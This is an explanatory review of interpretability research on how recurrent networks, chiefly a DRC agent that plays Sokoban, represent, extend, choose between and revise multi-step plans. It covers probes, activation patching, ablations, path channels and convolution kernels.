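# Explaining whole episodes from single steps: planning networks in Sokoban, mazes and chess, and the case of language agents

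## Single steps, whole episodes and the tools used to connect them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computation inside neural networks produces their behaviour. Researchers usually explain a single run by working out which internal parts of the network produced the output from a given input. But an agent runs its network many times. A program that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, runs its network once per move, and a level may take fifty moves. Does explaining one run also explain all fifty moves?

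Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of network: a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, networks that steer a mouse through a maze, and the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. All operate in small environments with exact rules, so researchers can compare what a network represents at one moment with what the agent does later.

### The agent loop

In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, runs its network and takes an action. In Sokoban, the observation is an image or grid encoding of the board, and the actions are moves up, down, left or right. The action changes the environment, which then supplies the next observation. An episode is the whole sequence of steps from the start of a level, maze or game to its end. A policy is the agent's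 rule for choosing actions. Some networks keep part of their activations (the numbers their units compute) from one step to the next, and these retained activations are called the hidden state.

Three equations describe the loop:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

$$a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = E(s_t, a_t)$$

At each step, the agent computes its new hidden state $h_t$ from the old one and the current observation $o_t$, then picks the action $a_t$ from the new hidden state. The environment's rules $E$ determine the next state and observation from the environment's present state $s_t$ and the action. This simplifies the framework in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) for agents that see only part of their surroundings. In that framework, the update also takes the last action as an input, and the environment may involve chance. A single step can contain several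 internal passes. The Sokoban network runs through its layers three times before each move, and researchers call each pass a tick.

One step can shape later ones through the hidden state, because $h_t$ feeds into $h_{t+1}$. Agents often need such a memory because, as *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, they generally can't see the environment's full state. Sokoban is an exception. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes it as fully observable and deterministic, meaning that the whole board is in view and nothing happens by chance. A Sokoban network therefore doesn't need to remember where the boxes are, but its hidden state can usefully carry forward the results of earlier computation, such as a half-finished route.

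The environment also carries information from one step to the next. In Sokoban, a pushed box stays where it is, and because the agent cannot pull boxes, some pushes are irreversible. Even a network with no memory can act differently at the next step because the board has changed.

The weights are another carrier. They stay fixed throughout an episode, so they hold no information about the current game, but they make the same input produce the same computation. If a network without any hidden state finds a good route from one square, it may well compute the rest of that route afresh from the next square. Someone watching the moves could not tell this from the execution of a stored plan. The chess network that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* works this way, since it received each board position as a separate input.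 To find out which carrier connects the steps, researchers have to look inside the network or intervene on it.

Composition means explaining an episode by applying the same single-step explanation repeatedly, together with whatever passes between steps. Running the exact $f$, $\pi$ and $E$ in sequence reproduces the whole episode, but this only plays the game on a computer and explains nothing. An explanation replaces $f$ and $\pi$ with something simpler that a person can follow, and that will sometimes be wrong. If it predicted 99% of moves correctly and its errors were independent, it would get fifty moves in a row right about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). At 95% per move, it would do so about 8% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some matter more than others. A Sokoban agent can recover from a wasted walk across the board, but one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.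 Accuracy on single moves is therefore not enough to show whether the explanation works for a whole episode.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe learns a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, computes the score $w_k \cdot g$ from the activations $g$, and returns the answer with the highest score. In Sokoban, for example, a probe can use the activations at one square to predict whether the agent will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction.

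A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The probe may also compute the feature itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reports the concern that a complex probe can infer features the network never uses. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and training comparison probes. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on the raw observation, and Jenner and colleagues used a copy of the chess network with random weights. If the comparison probe does badly, the trained network must have contributed something. However, even a highly accurate probe could be detecting unused leftovers. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Planning in a recurrent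 neural network that plays Sokoban* that ruling this out requires editing the activations so that the probe's output changes, then checking that the behaviour changes accordingly.

Such an edit is an intervention. One kind, activation patching, replaces an activation with the one from a run on a slightly different input. For example, one might run a chess network on a position and on the same position with one pawn removed, then copy the activation for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network's preferred move changes, that activation held information that depended on the pawn and affected the choice of move.

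The direction of the swap affects what one can conclude. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that inserting an activation from the altered run into the original run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Inserting an original activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. These tests can give different results. If the output needs both components A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, even though A is part of the mechanism. If either component is enough, damaging A alone has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but that is only one possibility. A patching result also applies only to the inputs tested and to what differs between them. Zhang and Nanda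 (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, add that the choice of method and metric can change the findings.

Ablation is a cruder tool that removes or neutralises a component, often by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, to see what the network loses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) used it to study the link between steps. They set the previous value of part of the Sokoban network's hidden state to zero and recomputed that part from the previous observation only. This removes the long-term information stored there but spares short-term computation. Ablation's general weakness is that zero has no special meaning for most activations, so a network may fail only because the altered values are unlike any that occurred in training.

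Steering adds a vector to the activations in order to push the network towards a particular representation. Bush and colleagues took the vector from a probe. If $g$ stands for the activations at one square and $w_k$ for the probe's weights for answer $k$, the edit is

$$g' = g + w_k$$

To turn the agent away from a corridor, for instance, one adds the vector for "the agent will never step here again" at the corridor's squares. Taufeeque and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, used a more sparing edit. Writing $h$ for the activations and $p$ for the probe's weights, they set

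$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Multiplying both sides by $p$ shows that this edit raises the probe's score to the chosen level $\alpha$ if it was below that level, and otherwise changes nothing. It is the smallest edit that has this effect. We still have to choose $\alpha$ carefully, since a low value may have no effect and a high one can disrupt the network.

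### Four tests for an explanation

With these tools, a single-step explanation can face four tests, each asking for more than the one before:

1. From the activations at the present step, the explanation predicts the next action.
2. It predicts the later trajectory: where the agent will go and what it will push, many steps ahead.
3. An intervention that researchers design from the explanation changes the rest of the episode in the way they predicted.
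4. The explanation includes the rule by which the representation changes after each action.

Predicting the next action involves only $\pi$, the second equation of the loop, but predicting a trajectory is harder. The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues gives a formal condition for reading a plan out of a network. A simple model $m$ must satisfy $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$, where $z_t$ is the network's state now and $s_k$ is a hypothetical state of the environment at some later step $k$. Because $s_k$ is an input, the condition covers what the agent would do if the board reached that state, but not whether it will. To get a trajectory, one must start from the present board, apply the predicted action, work out the new board from the rules and repeat. After one wrong action, all later predictions are made on a different board from the agent's. If a network marks squares with the directions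 of future moves, the marks also don't show when each move will happen, and Bush and colleagues note that such a plan usually leaves it unclear which planned path the agent will follow.

The claim an intervention supports depends on how much of the episode the researchers score. An edit that flips the next move supports a claim about that move. On levels with a short and a long route, Bush and colleagues set a stricter criterion, counting an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. They added the vectors that discourage the short route again at every step. A success therefore shows that the representation governs behaviour while the researchers keep reapplying the edit, but not whether a single edit would survive the network's own updating.

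The last test concerns that updating and involves $f$. For example, a representation might mark each square with the direction in which the next box will leave it. Once the box has left, the mark has to disappear, or change if another box is due to cross the same square in a different direction. An account that covers how the marks produce moves but omits how moves alter the marks explains each step separately but not how one step leads to the next. A network without hidden state has nothing to update, so the test is instead whether its computation on the new board arrives at the rest of the earlier plan or at a different plan.

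### Plan, look-ahead and search

People use "planning" loosely, and the main papers on Sokoban use it in different ways. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions. The network causally represents a plan if a simple model can extract it with sufficient accuracy and if changes to the network's state alter the plan as that model predicts. Search is a process that generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network could therefore represent a plan and act on it without any search.

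Reinforcement-learning researchers had usually reserved "planning" for agents that consult an explicit model of their world. The Sokoban network has no such model, so Bush and colleagues relaxed this requirement. They say an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of potential future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Bush and colleagues treat evaluation as part of planning, while Taufeeque and colleagues treat it as part of search. A network that holds exactly one route and follows it without ever weighing it against anything therefore has a causally represented plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, but does not plan in Bush and colleagues' sense. Bush and colleagues count it as evidence of evaluation when an agent avoids or improves a bad plan, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues looked for competing plans that exist at the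 same time and for some comparison of their values. A network that repairs one route until it works could meet the first standard but not the second, so the two papers can describe similar behaviour differently without disagreeing about the facts.

Look-ahead, which falls between having a plan and searching, means using a representation of future moves, along at least one line of play, to choose the present move. Jenner and colleagues chose the term for chess and stated that they examined single lines and did not test whether the network compares several, which they would call search. A line of play in chess also includes the opponent's replies, which the network does not choose, so it is not quite a plan in the Sokoban sense of the agent's own future actions.

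None of these terms specifies how long a representation lasts. A network could search again at every move and retain nothing, or it could choose one route at the start, without comparing it with others, and follow it for fifty steps.

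## Where the Sokoban network stores its future moves

In Sokoban, a plan often has to hold for dozens of moves. The board is a grid of walls and floor, with boxes on some squares and targets on others. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, if that square is free. The player wins when every box is on a target.

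Because the player can't pull boxes, a box in a corner stays there for good, and if that corner isn't a target the level is lost. Pushing boxes in the wrong order can also be a mistake. A box that reaches its target early may block the only corridor to another target, and the player can avoid this only by working out how the board will look many moves later. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm for it stays fast as the boards grow.

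The levels come from Boxoban, a computer-generated collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) released in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, together with the network described below. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid. The outer squares are always walls, which leaves 8 × 8 squares to play on. The easiest set, called "unfiltered", has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels. To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network, reset its hidden state at every step so that it had no memory between moves, and kept only the levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. They filtered again for the 3,332 hard levels, using a larger network with memory. The "hard" label therefore reflects difficulty for earlier networks, and the easier sets contain the occasional difficult level.

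Solving a level earns 10 points. Pushing a box onto a target earns 1 point and pushing one off loses 1 point. Each step loses 0.01 points in Guez and colleagues' training, and 0.1 in the later training by Taufeeque and colleagues for their 2024 paper. With the larger penalty, a level solved in 30 moves, the median solution length for the unfiltered training levels, earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points. An agent that rushes one box onto a target and blocks the rest gets 1 point at once but misses the 10, so the rewards favour foresight, although none is given for planning itself.

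### The DRC network

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind write DRC(D, N) for a version with D layers that run N times per step. Most of the interpretability work concerns DRC(3,3), which chooses each move as follows.

An encoder first turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers per square. It consists of convolutions, which compute each square's new values from its old values and those of its neighbours, using the same small set of weights at every square.

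Three ConvLSTM layers then process this grid. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that regulate what its memory keeps, and a ConvLSTM lays that memory out as a grid matching the board. Each layer maintains two such grids, a cell state $c$ and an output $h$, with 32 channels each. A channel is a map of the board with one number per square. At each tick the layer updates every number in the two grids as follows:

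$$c_{\text{new}} = f\,c_{\text{old}} + i\,j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o\,\tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The gate $f$ determines how much of the old cell state remains, $i$ supplies new content, $j$ determines how much of that content enters the cell state, and $o$ scales the output. The layer computes all four with 3 × 3 convolutions from the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and its own output at the previous tick. The bottom layer uses the top layer's output from the previous tick in place of a lower layer's output.

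After the third tick, a fully connected network takes the top layer's output across the whole board as input. It outputs a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward for use in training.

The network runs its three layers in sequence on each of three ticks, which makes nine layers of computation before each move. The next move starts with the values of $h$ and $c$ from the last tick, so any information in them can pass from one step to the next. A 3 × 3 convolution carries information only one square at a time. To spread some information faster, the network also computes the average and maximum of each channel over the board and feeds a weighted mixture of these back to every square.

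Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125 parameters. About 0.8 million of them sit in the fully connected part at the end, which leaves fewer than half a million for the encoder and the layers that would have to hold any plan. (Guez and colleagues printed a figure of 2,042,376, but they later confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that some of their counts were typographical errors and that the two architectures are of comparable size.)

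This network learned from rewards alone, over about two billion steps. Researchers call its training "model-free" because the network was not given the rules of Sokoban or a simulator to try moves in. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, on a symbolic 8 × 8 board with seven numbers per square. Where the two groups agree, their evidence comes from separately trained networks with different kinds of input.

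### What Guez and colleagues inferred from behaviour

Guez and colleagues studied the agent's behaviour without looking inside the network, an approach they called "behaviourist". They asked whether the agent could do what one would expect of a planner: cope with new situations, learn from little data and make use of extra time.

DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels, none of which it had seen in training. An agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates a classical planning algorithm solved 56%. Guez and colleagues also trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. Performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and by 18.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1). When they restricted training to 10,000 levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3)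 also solved more medium levels when it had some idle steps before its first move. From these results, they concluded that the network had learned an algorithm for approximate planning that spreads its computation over many steps.

The solve rates alone are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a ResNet, a large convolutional network without memory, solved 96% of the same levels. The results with extra boxes and idle steps are harder to explain without planning, but Bush and colleagues thought a complex set of learned rules of thumb could still have produced the behaviour. And if the network does have a plan, its behaviour doesn't show where in the network the plan is.

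### Reading the board square by square

In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends on the squares next to it, and a ConvLSTM has a set of activations for every square. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would record its plan locally, with each square's activations describing what will happen at that square. They defined two properties to look for:

- Agent approach direction: whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction it will come the next time.
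- Box push direction: whether the agent will push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

Each property has one of five values, the four directions or "never". The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the steps of an episode only after it ended.

They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe received only the 32 cell-state values at one square of one layer and had 160 parameters, one weight for each value and each possible answer. A larger version received the surrounding 3 × 3 patch and had 1,440. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", a useless probe that always gives this answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's positive answers that are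 right) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Averaging F1 over the five answers gives each answer equal weight, however rare it is.

Probes on the network's activations did far better than the comparison probes on the raw observation. Including the neighbouring squares helped the raw-observation probes a good deal, because nearby walls and boxes limit where a box can go, but it hardly helped the probes on the activations. The network had evidently already gathered the relevant information from elsewhere on the board and placed it at the square being probed. Scores were similar in all three layers, so no single layer holds the plan.

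Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) built similar probes but gave them $h$ and $c$ from all three layers at once, 192 numbers per square. They trained and tested the probes on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then. Their agent probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next leave a square, while Bush and colleagues' predicts the direction from which it will arrive. Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe reached an F1 of 86.4%, and their agent probe reached 72.3%.

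The box probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is more steps than a typical unfiltered level takes to solve. This figure counts only moves the agent made, so predicting pushes that never happen doesn't lower it, though it does lower the F1. By the four tests set out earlier, these probes go well beyond the next action and recover much of the later trajectory, but not the order of the moves.

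### Editing what the probes read

To test whether the network uses this information, Taufeeque and colleagues applied the edit described earlier, the smallest one that raises a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$. The edit moves only along the probe's weights $p$, because any change at right angles to them would make it larger without affecting the score. If the score for "up" is 4 and $\alpha$ is 30, for example, the edit adds $26\,p/\lVert p \rVert^2$. The researchers also set the scores for the other three directions and for "no visit" to zero, to remove competing instructions from the square.

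Edits with the box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, compared with only 7.1% for the agent probe. The second figure is surprisingly low, because the direction in which the agent will next leave its current square is its next move. Other probes did no better. One that predicts which box the agent will move next had an F1 of 74.2%, slightly above the agent probe, but its edits worked in 5.5% of cases. High accuracy at reading a property was thus a poor guide to whether editing that property would change the agent's action.

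Taufeeque and colleagues observed that the agent seemed to resist pushes that would obviously ruin the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when it would later have to be moved away from it. This may explain why half of the box edits failed. They therefore also computed a best-case score, trying all three alternative directions in each situation and counting a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious deadlock. By this measure the box probe scored 82.5% and the agent probe 20.7%.

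The best-case scores are less impressive than they look, because three attempts would succeed more often than one by chance alone. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one of three would succeed about 87% of the time. The same calculation gives about 20% for the agent probe. Deadlocks may well explain many of the failures, but the rise from 49.3% to 82.5% doesn't show that they do. The researchers also suggest that edits failed because they changed only one square and left the old plan in the activations at other squares. The scores do show that the network's choice of move depends much more on its record of where the boxes will go than on what the agent probe reads.

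These edits don't show whether the network stores its plan between steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same kind of box probe on a ResNet, which has no hidden state and so computes everything from the current board. The probe reached an F1 of 84.5% and predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. A network can therefore represent a long plan at every step without carrying any of it over from the previous one. To show that the DRC keeps its plan between steps, researchers had to interfere with its memory.

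### From probes to path channels

Early results suggested that probes might be more complicated than necessary. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, networks meant to split activations into a larger number of separately meaningful features. Every interpretable feature they found this way already existed as a single channel of the Sokoban network. Individual channels predicted the next action better than the autoencoder features did, and about as well as probes that combined all channels.

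In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues followed this up by inspecting all 96 channels of $h$, 32 in each of the three layers. They found that many can be read directly as maps of future movement, and called these *path channels*. For instance, a channel for downward pushes is strongly active on the squares from which a box will later move down. In many channels the map is shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and in some a strongly negative value marks a future move.

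They sorted the channels into groups. The last column of the table shows how often editing each group changed the agent's next move as intended, where the paper reports this.

| Group | What the channels mark | Number | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | Squares from which a box will move in a given direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement | Squares from which the agent will move in a given direction | 10 | 53.2% |
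| Combined path | Future movement in two or more directions | 29 | – |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | The next move, on every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Entity | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent | 8 | – |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 | – |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels together make up the 59 path channels. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information.

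To check the labels, the researchers tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from simple features. For box-movement channels, reconstructions that used both the present board and the agent's future moves had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 for the present board alone. These channels therefore mostly reflect future moves, although much of their activity remains unexplained. Some of it may come from plans that the network considered and dropped, which don't appear in the agent's actual moves.

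Path channels also differ in how far ahead they predict moves. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where the predicted move will happen than on one where it won't. Short-term channels have a high AUC for moves up to about 10 steps away, and long-term channels for moves from then until the end of the episode. Three of the six channels for downward pushes are long-term.

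The division between long-term and short-term channels lets the network store two future moves for the same square, whereas the earlier probes' labels allow only one. Suppose one box must be pushed right from a square, and another must later be pushed down from it. Bush and colleagues label that square "right" until the first push and "down" afterwards. In the network, the long-term "down" channel is active well before the first push, and the short-term "down" channel becomes active only after that push.

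### Erasing the stored part

The single-step cache ablation described earlier erases a channel's long-term information but spares its short-term computation, so it tests whether the network relies on what these channels retain. On medium levels, ablating all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while ablating the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

Part of that difference could be due to the larger number of path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation on 37 path channels picked at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%, about four times the 10.5% loss from ablating the 37 non-path channels. Unlike the ResNet, the DRC depends on a plan that it carries from one step to the next. The 10.5% loss means that the non-path channels also retain something useful. The test used levels that Guez and colleagues had selected because a memoryless network failed on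 them. The loss could well be smaller on easier levels, where recomputing the plan from the board is more often enough.

Further ablations showed that most of the information this network passes between steps travels through the output $h$, rather than the cell state $c$, which is the long-term store in an ordinary LSTM. Replacing $h$ with its average value at the start of every step left the network unable to solve any level, while doing the same to $c$ reduced performance by only about 21%. This doesn't undermine Bush and colleagues' probes, which read $c$, because the $c$ and $h$ grids look very similar.

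### What the intervention scores mean

To produce the scores in the table, Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 steps from Boxoban levels and edited the channels according to their labels. They counted an edit as a success when the agent took the alternative move it called for. The next-action channels score highest, but this is weak evidence about plans. The final part of the network turns the pooled next-action channels into a move, so editing them changes a decision the network has already made.

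The box-movement channels are a better test because they encode where boxes will go rather than which key to press next. Editing them worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing the box- and agent-movement channels together worked in 88.1%. The paper compares these results with the best-case scores of the 2024 probes, which were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to how probes learn. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely tend to be active in the same places as the plan. For example, boxes usually end up on targets, so a channel that marks targets may help to predict pushes without causing any. An edit along the probe's weights changes these channels too, so less of the edit goes into the channels that control the move.

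That account is plausible, but there isn't much difference to explain for boxes. The margins of error are 2.1 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probe, so the two ranges overlap. For the agent, the improvement from 20.7% to 53.2% is far too large to be noise.

The agent-movement channels' score of 53.2% is low compared with the other groups' scores. These channels affect the choice of move only while the agent is walking without pushing a box. During a push, the box-movement channels determine where the agent goes, and editing the agent's own path has little effect. The researchers did not restrict the test to steps without a push, so the score averages over both kinds of step and doesn't show that the network ignores its planned walking route half of the time.

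All of these scores concern a single move, so they don't measure whether edits can redirect an entire episode. That depends on how the network updates its plan after an edit.

### Four more networks

The 96 hand-labelled channels all come from one network. To see whether other training runs produce similar channels, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random starting point. Instead of labelling these by hand, they wrote a program that computes how well each channel predicts each kind of future move, allowing for shifted maps and reversed signs, and assigns a label if the AUC exceeds 0.95. A channel counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps away better than the next move.

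In each of the four networks, the procedure found 21 to 28 box-movement channels, 6 to 8 agent-movement channels, and 3 or 4 of each kind of next-action channel. All four had both short-term and long-term channels, though one had only two long-term channels. The networks also shared the weight patterns that extend a plan from square to square.

The counts are approximate because the procedure misses some channels and mislabels others. Compared with the hand-made labels on the original network, it identified box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. For the additional networks, the paper reports the channels and their connecting weights, but no cache ablations or intervention scores. Training appears to produce path channels reliably in this architecture, but the causal evidence that individual channels control the agent's moves comes from one network.

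## How the Sokoban network builds and revises its plan

At the start of a level, the path channels hold no plan. The network fills them over the first few steps, and it often changes a route before the agent has pushed anything. Bush and colleagues observed this by using probes to read the plan at successive steps and ticks. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the network first marked a direct but impassable route, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to.

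These are individual examples, and Bush and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative. It shows that the plan changes but not what causes the change. To find the cause, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that its convolutions apply at every square. The network uses the same kernels at every tick of every step, so a rule found in them should hold throughout an episode.

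### A simpler version of the update

Of the four gates in each ConvLSTM layer, the network hardly needs one. When Taufeeque and colleagues fixed $f$, which retains the old cell state, at its average value, performance fell by only 2.66%. Doing the same to any of the other three gates left the network unable to solve a single level. They therefore treated the old cell state's contribution as a constant $\mu$, which gives

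$$h_{\text{new}} \approx o\,\tanh(\mu + i\,j)$$

This is an approximation, since averaging out the old cell state itself costs about a fifth of the network's performance.

The gates take their input from three places. For $o$, the calculation is

$$o = \tanh(W_e * e + W_1 * h_{\text{below}} + W_2 * h_{\text{old}} + b)$$

where $*$ stands for convolution, $e$ is the encoded board, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the output of the layer below and $h_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's own output at the previous tick. The three $W$s are kernels and $b$ is a constant. The gates $i$ and $j$ have the same form with their own weights, except that $j$ always lies between 0 and 1. Because $o$ ranges from −1 to 1, it can make an activation negative as well as scale it. The network uses negative values to stop routes and to abandon them.

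### Starting, extending and stopping a route

The kernels in $W_e$ start the routes. The encoder contains only linear operations, so researchers can combine its weights with $W_e$ into a single kernel that maps the board's colours directly to a gate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that in these combined kernels, a box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activates squares behind it. In the channels for rightward pushes, for example, a box activates squares to its right, and a target activates squares to its left, where a rightward push would move a box closer to the target.

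*Plan-extension kernels*, in $W_1$ and $W_2$, then lengthen these segments. The linear ones continue a route in its present direction. If a box will move right from one square, it will arrive at the next square to the right, so a forward kernel activates the rightward channel there as well. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, because a box could have come from there. For a corridor with its squares numbered from left to right, and with $R(x)$ as the rightward channel's activation at square $x$, a simplified version of the rule is

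$$\text{input to } R(x) = w_f\,R(x-1) + w_b\,R(x+1) + s(x)$$

Here $w_f$ and $w_b$ are the forward and backward weights, and $s(x)$ represents the signals from the board that start or stop a route. The actual network spreads these terms over several channels and gates.

Suppose a box stands on square 1 and the target is square 7. The box needs six pushes to the right, one from each of squares 1 to 6. If the rightward channel is active at squares 1 and 6, one round of extension adds squares 2 and 5, and a second adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. Extending the route only forwards from square 1 would take five rounds.

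Turn kernels pass activity between channels for different directions. For example, if a box will move right into a square, a turn kernel activates the downward channel there so the route can turn. The same kernel handles turns in both forward and backward chains. Turn kernels have smaller weights than linear kernels, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it.

Each convolution can lengthen a segment by only one square. The network has several channels for each direction, spread over its three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues think this redundancy helps a route grow by more than one square in a single step. On a 20 × 20 board, routes had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. Activations weaken as a route gets longer, which causes problems on boards much larger than those in training.

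On their own, the extension kernels would extend a route past its destination. Taufeeque and colleagues calculated the kernels' effect on a finished rightward route and found that activity would spread onto the squares at both ends. The encoder and the channels that mark targets cancel this spread by adding negative contributions at those squares. Similar negative signals keep routes out of walls.

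Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels part of a *transition model*, the component of a planning program that specifies the state that follows each action. The term fits a single push, because the kernels encode where the box will be afterward. But the transition model in an ordinary Sokoban program takes the whole board and returns the whole board after the move, whereas the kernels work out one box's path from the squares around it, with obstacles represented as negative signals.

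### Two equally good routes

A box can leave a square in only one direction at a time, so the network must resolve conflicts when two routes cross or diverge. To study this, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down.

Given the kernels just described, the routes should develop as follows. In the first tick, the box activates squares below it in the downward channels and squares to its right in the rightward channels. The target activates squares above it and to its left. Over the next ticks, all four segments lengthen. At each of the two possible corners, which are diagonally opposite each other, turn kernels join a segment from the box to a segment from the target. The network now represents both complete routes. They share only the box's starting square, where the downward and rightward channels are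 both active.

Kernels between the channels for different directions then make those channels inhibit each other at the same square. Each direction also reinforces itself. The direction with the stronger activation therefore suppresses the weaker one, which then inhibits the stronger one less. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

A small lead can decide which direction the network chooses. As a made-up example, suppose each direction's next value is 1.5 times its current value minus 0.5 times the other's, with values limited to between 0 and 1. "Down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48.

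| Pass | Down | Right | Down, no inhibition | Right, no inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the two values doubles at each pass until one reaches zero. Without inhibition, both rise to the maximum and stay there.

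The real network behaved similarly. Both routes had similar activations at first, then the one that began by going down became stronger during steps 1 and 2 and the other disappeared. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the downward and rightward channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good causal evidence about how the network chooses, although it comes from a level they designed to produce a near-tie.

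Only the short-term path channels compete in this way, so a later push stored in a long-term channel doesn't interfere with an earlier push from the same square.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan wins for no good reason. They list this among the behaviours they can't yet explain. Winner-takes-all competition may be part of the explanation, because it amplifies small differences, so an irrelevant feature of the board could decide between two nearly equal plans.

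### Backing out of a dead end

A route extended square by square can run into a dead end, and the network then has to abandon squares it has already marked. It does this with the same extension kernels, which carry negative values along a route as well as positive ones. The backward kernels carry a negative value from the far end of the route to the start, and the forward kernels carry one from the start to the far end.

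Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20 × 20 level with three decision points, D1, D2 and D3. The failed route began at the target, so the network was building it in reverse. A chain that grows upwards from the target therefore represents a box that will move down to it.

At D1, the chain could continue upwards or turn left. Linear kernels are stronger than turn kernels, so the upward chain suppressed the leftward one. It hit a wall at D2, turned, and continued until it hit another wall at D3. There the gate $o$ became strongly negative and produced a negative activation on the wall squares. The forward kernels carried this negative activation from D3 back towards D2, and the chain weakened all the way to D1. The leftward chain from D1 was then no longer suppressed, so it could grow, and it eventually met the chain coming from the box. The network had found the correct route by step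 9.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values near D3 to positive ones of the same size. The network didn't backtrack, and its plan ran through the wall.

They also tested the mechanism on 512 levels. They looked for steps where a planned square lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square had been negative in the same path channel. They then made the neighbour's value positive and counted a success if the planned square no longer lost activation. This worked in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels (±5.0 points) and 48.9% for short-term ones (±3.3 points).

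Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the fact that negative values in short-term channels can also come from competition between directions or from rules that help the agent avoid deadlocks. They expect that filtering out these cases would raise the score. That is plausible, but until someone does the filtering, backtracking has strong support only in the long-term channels.

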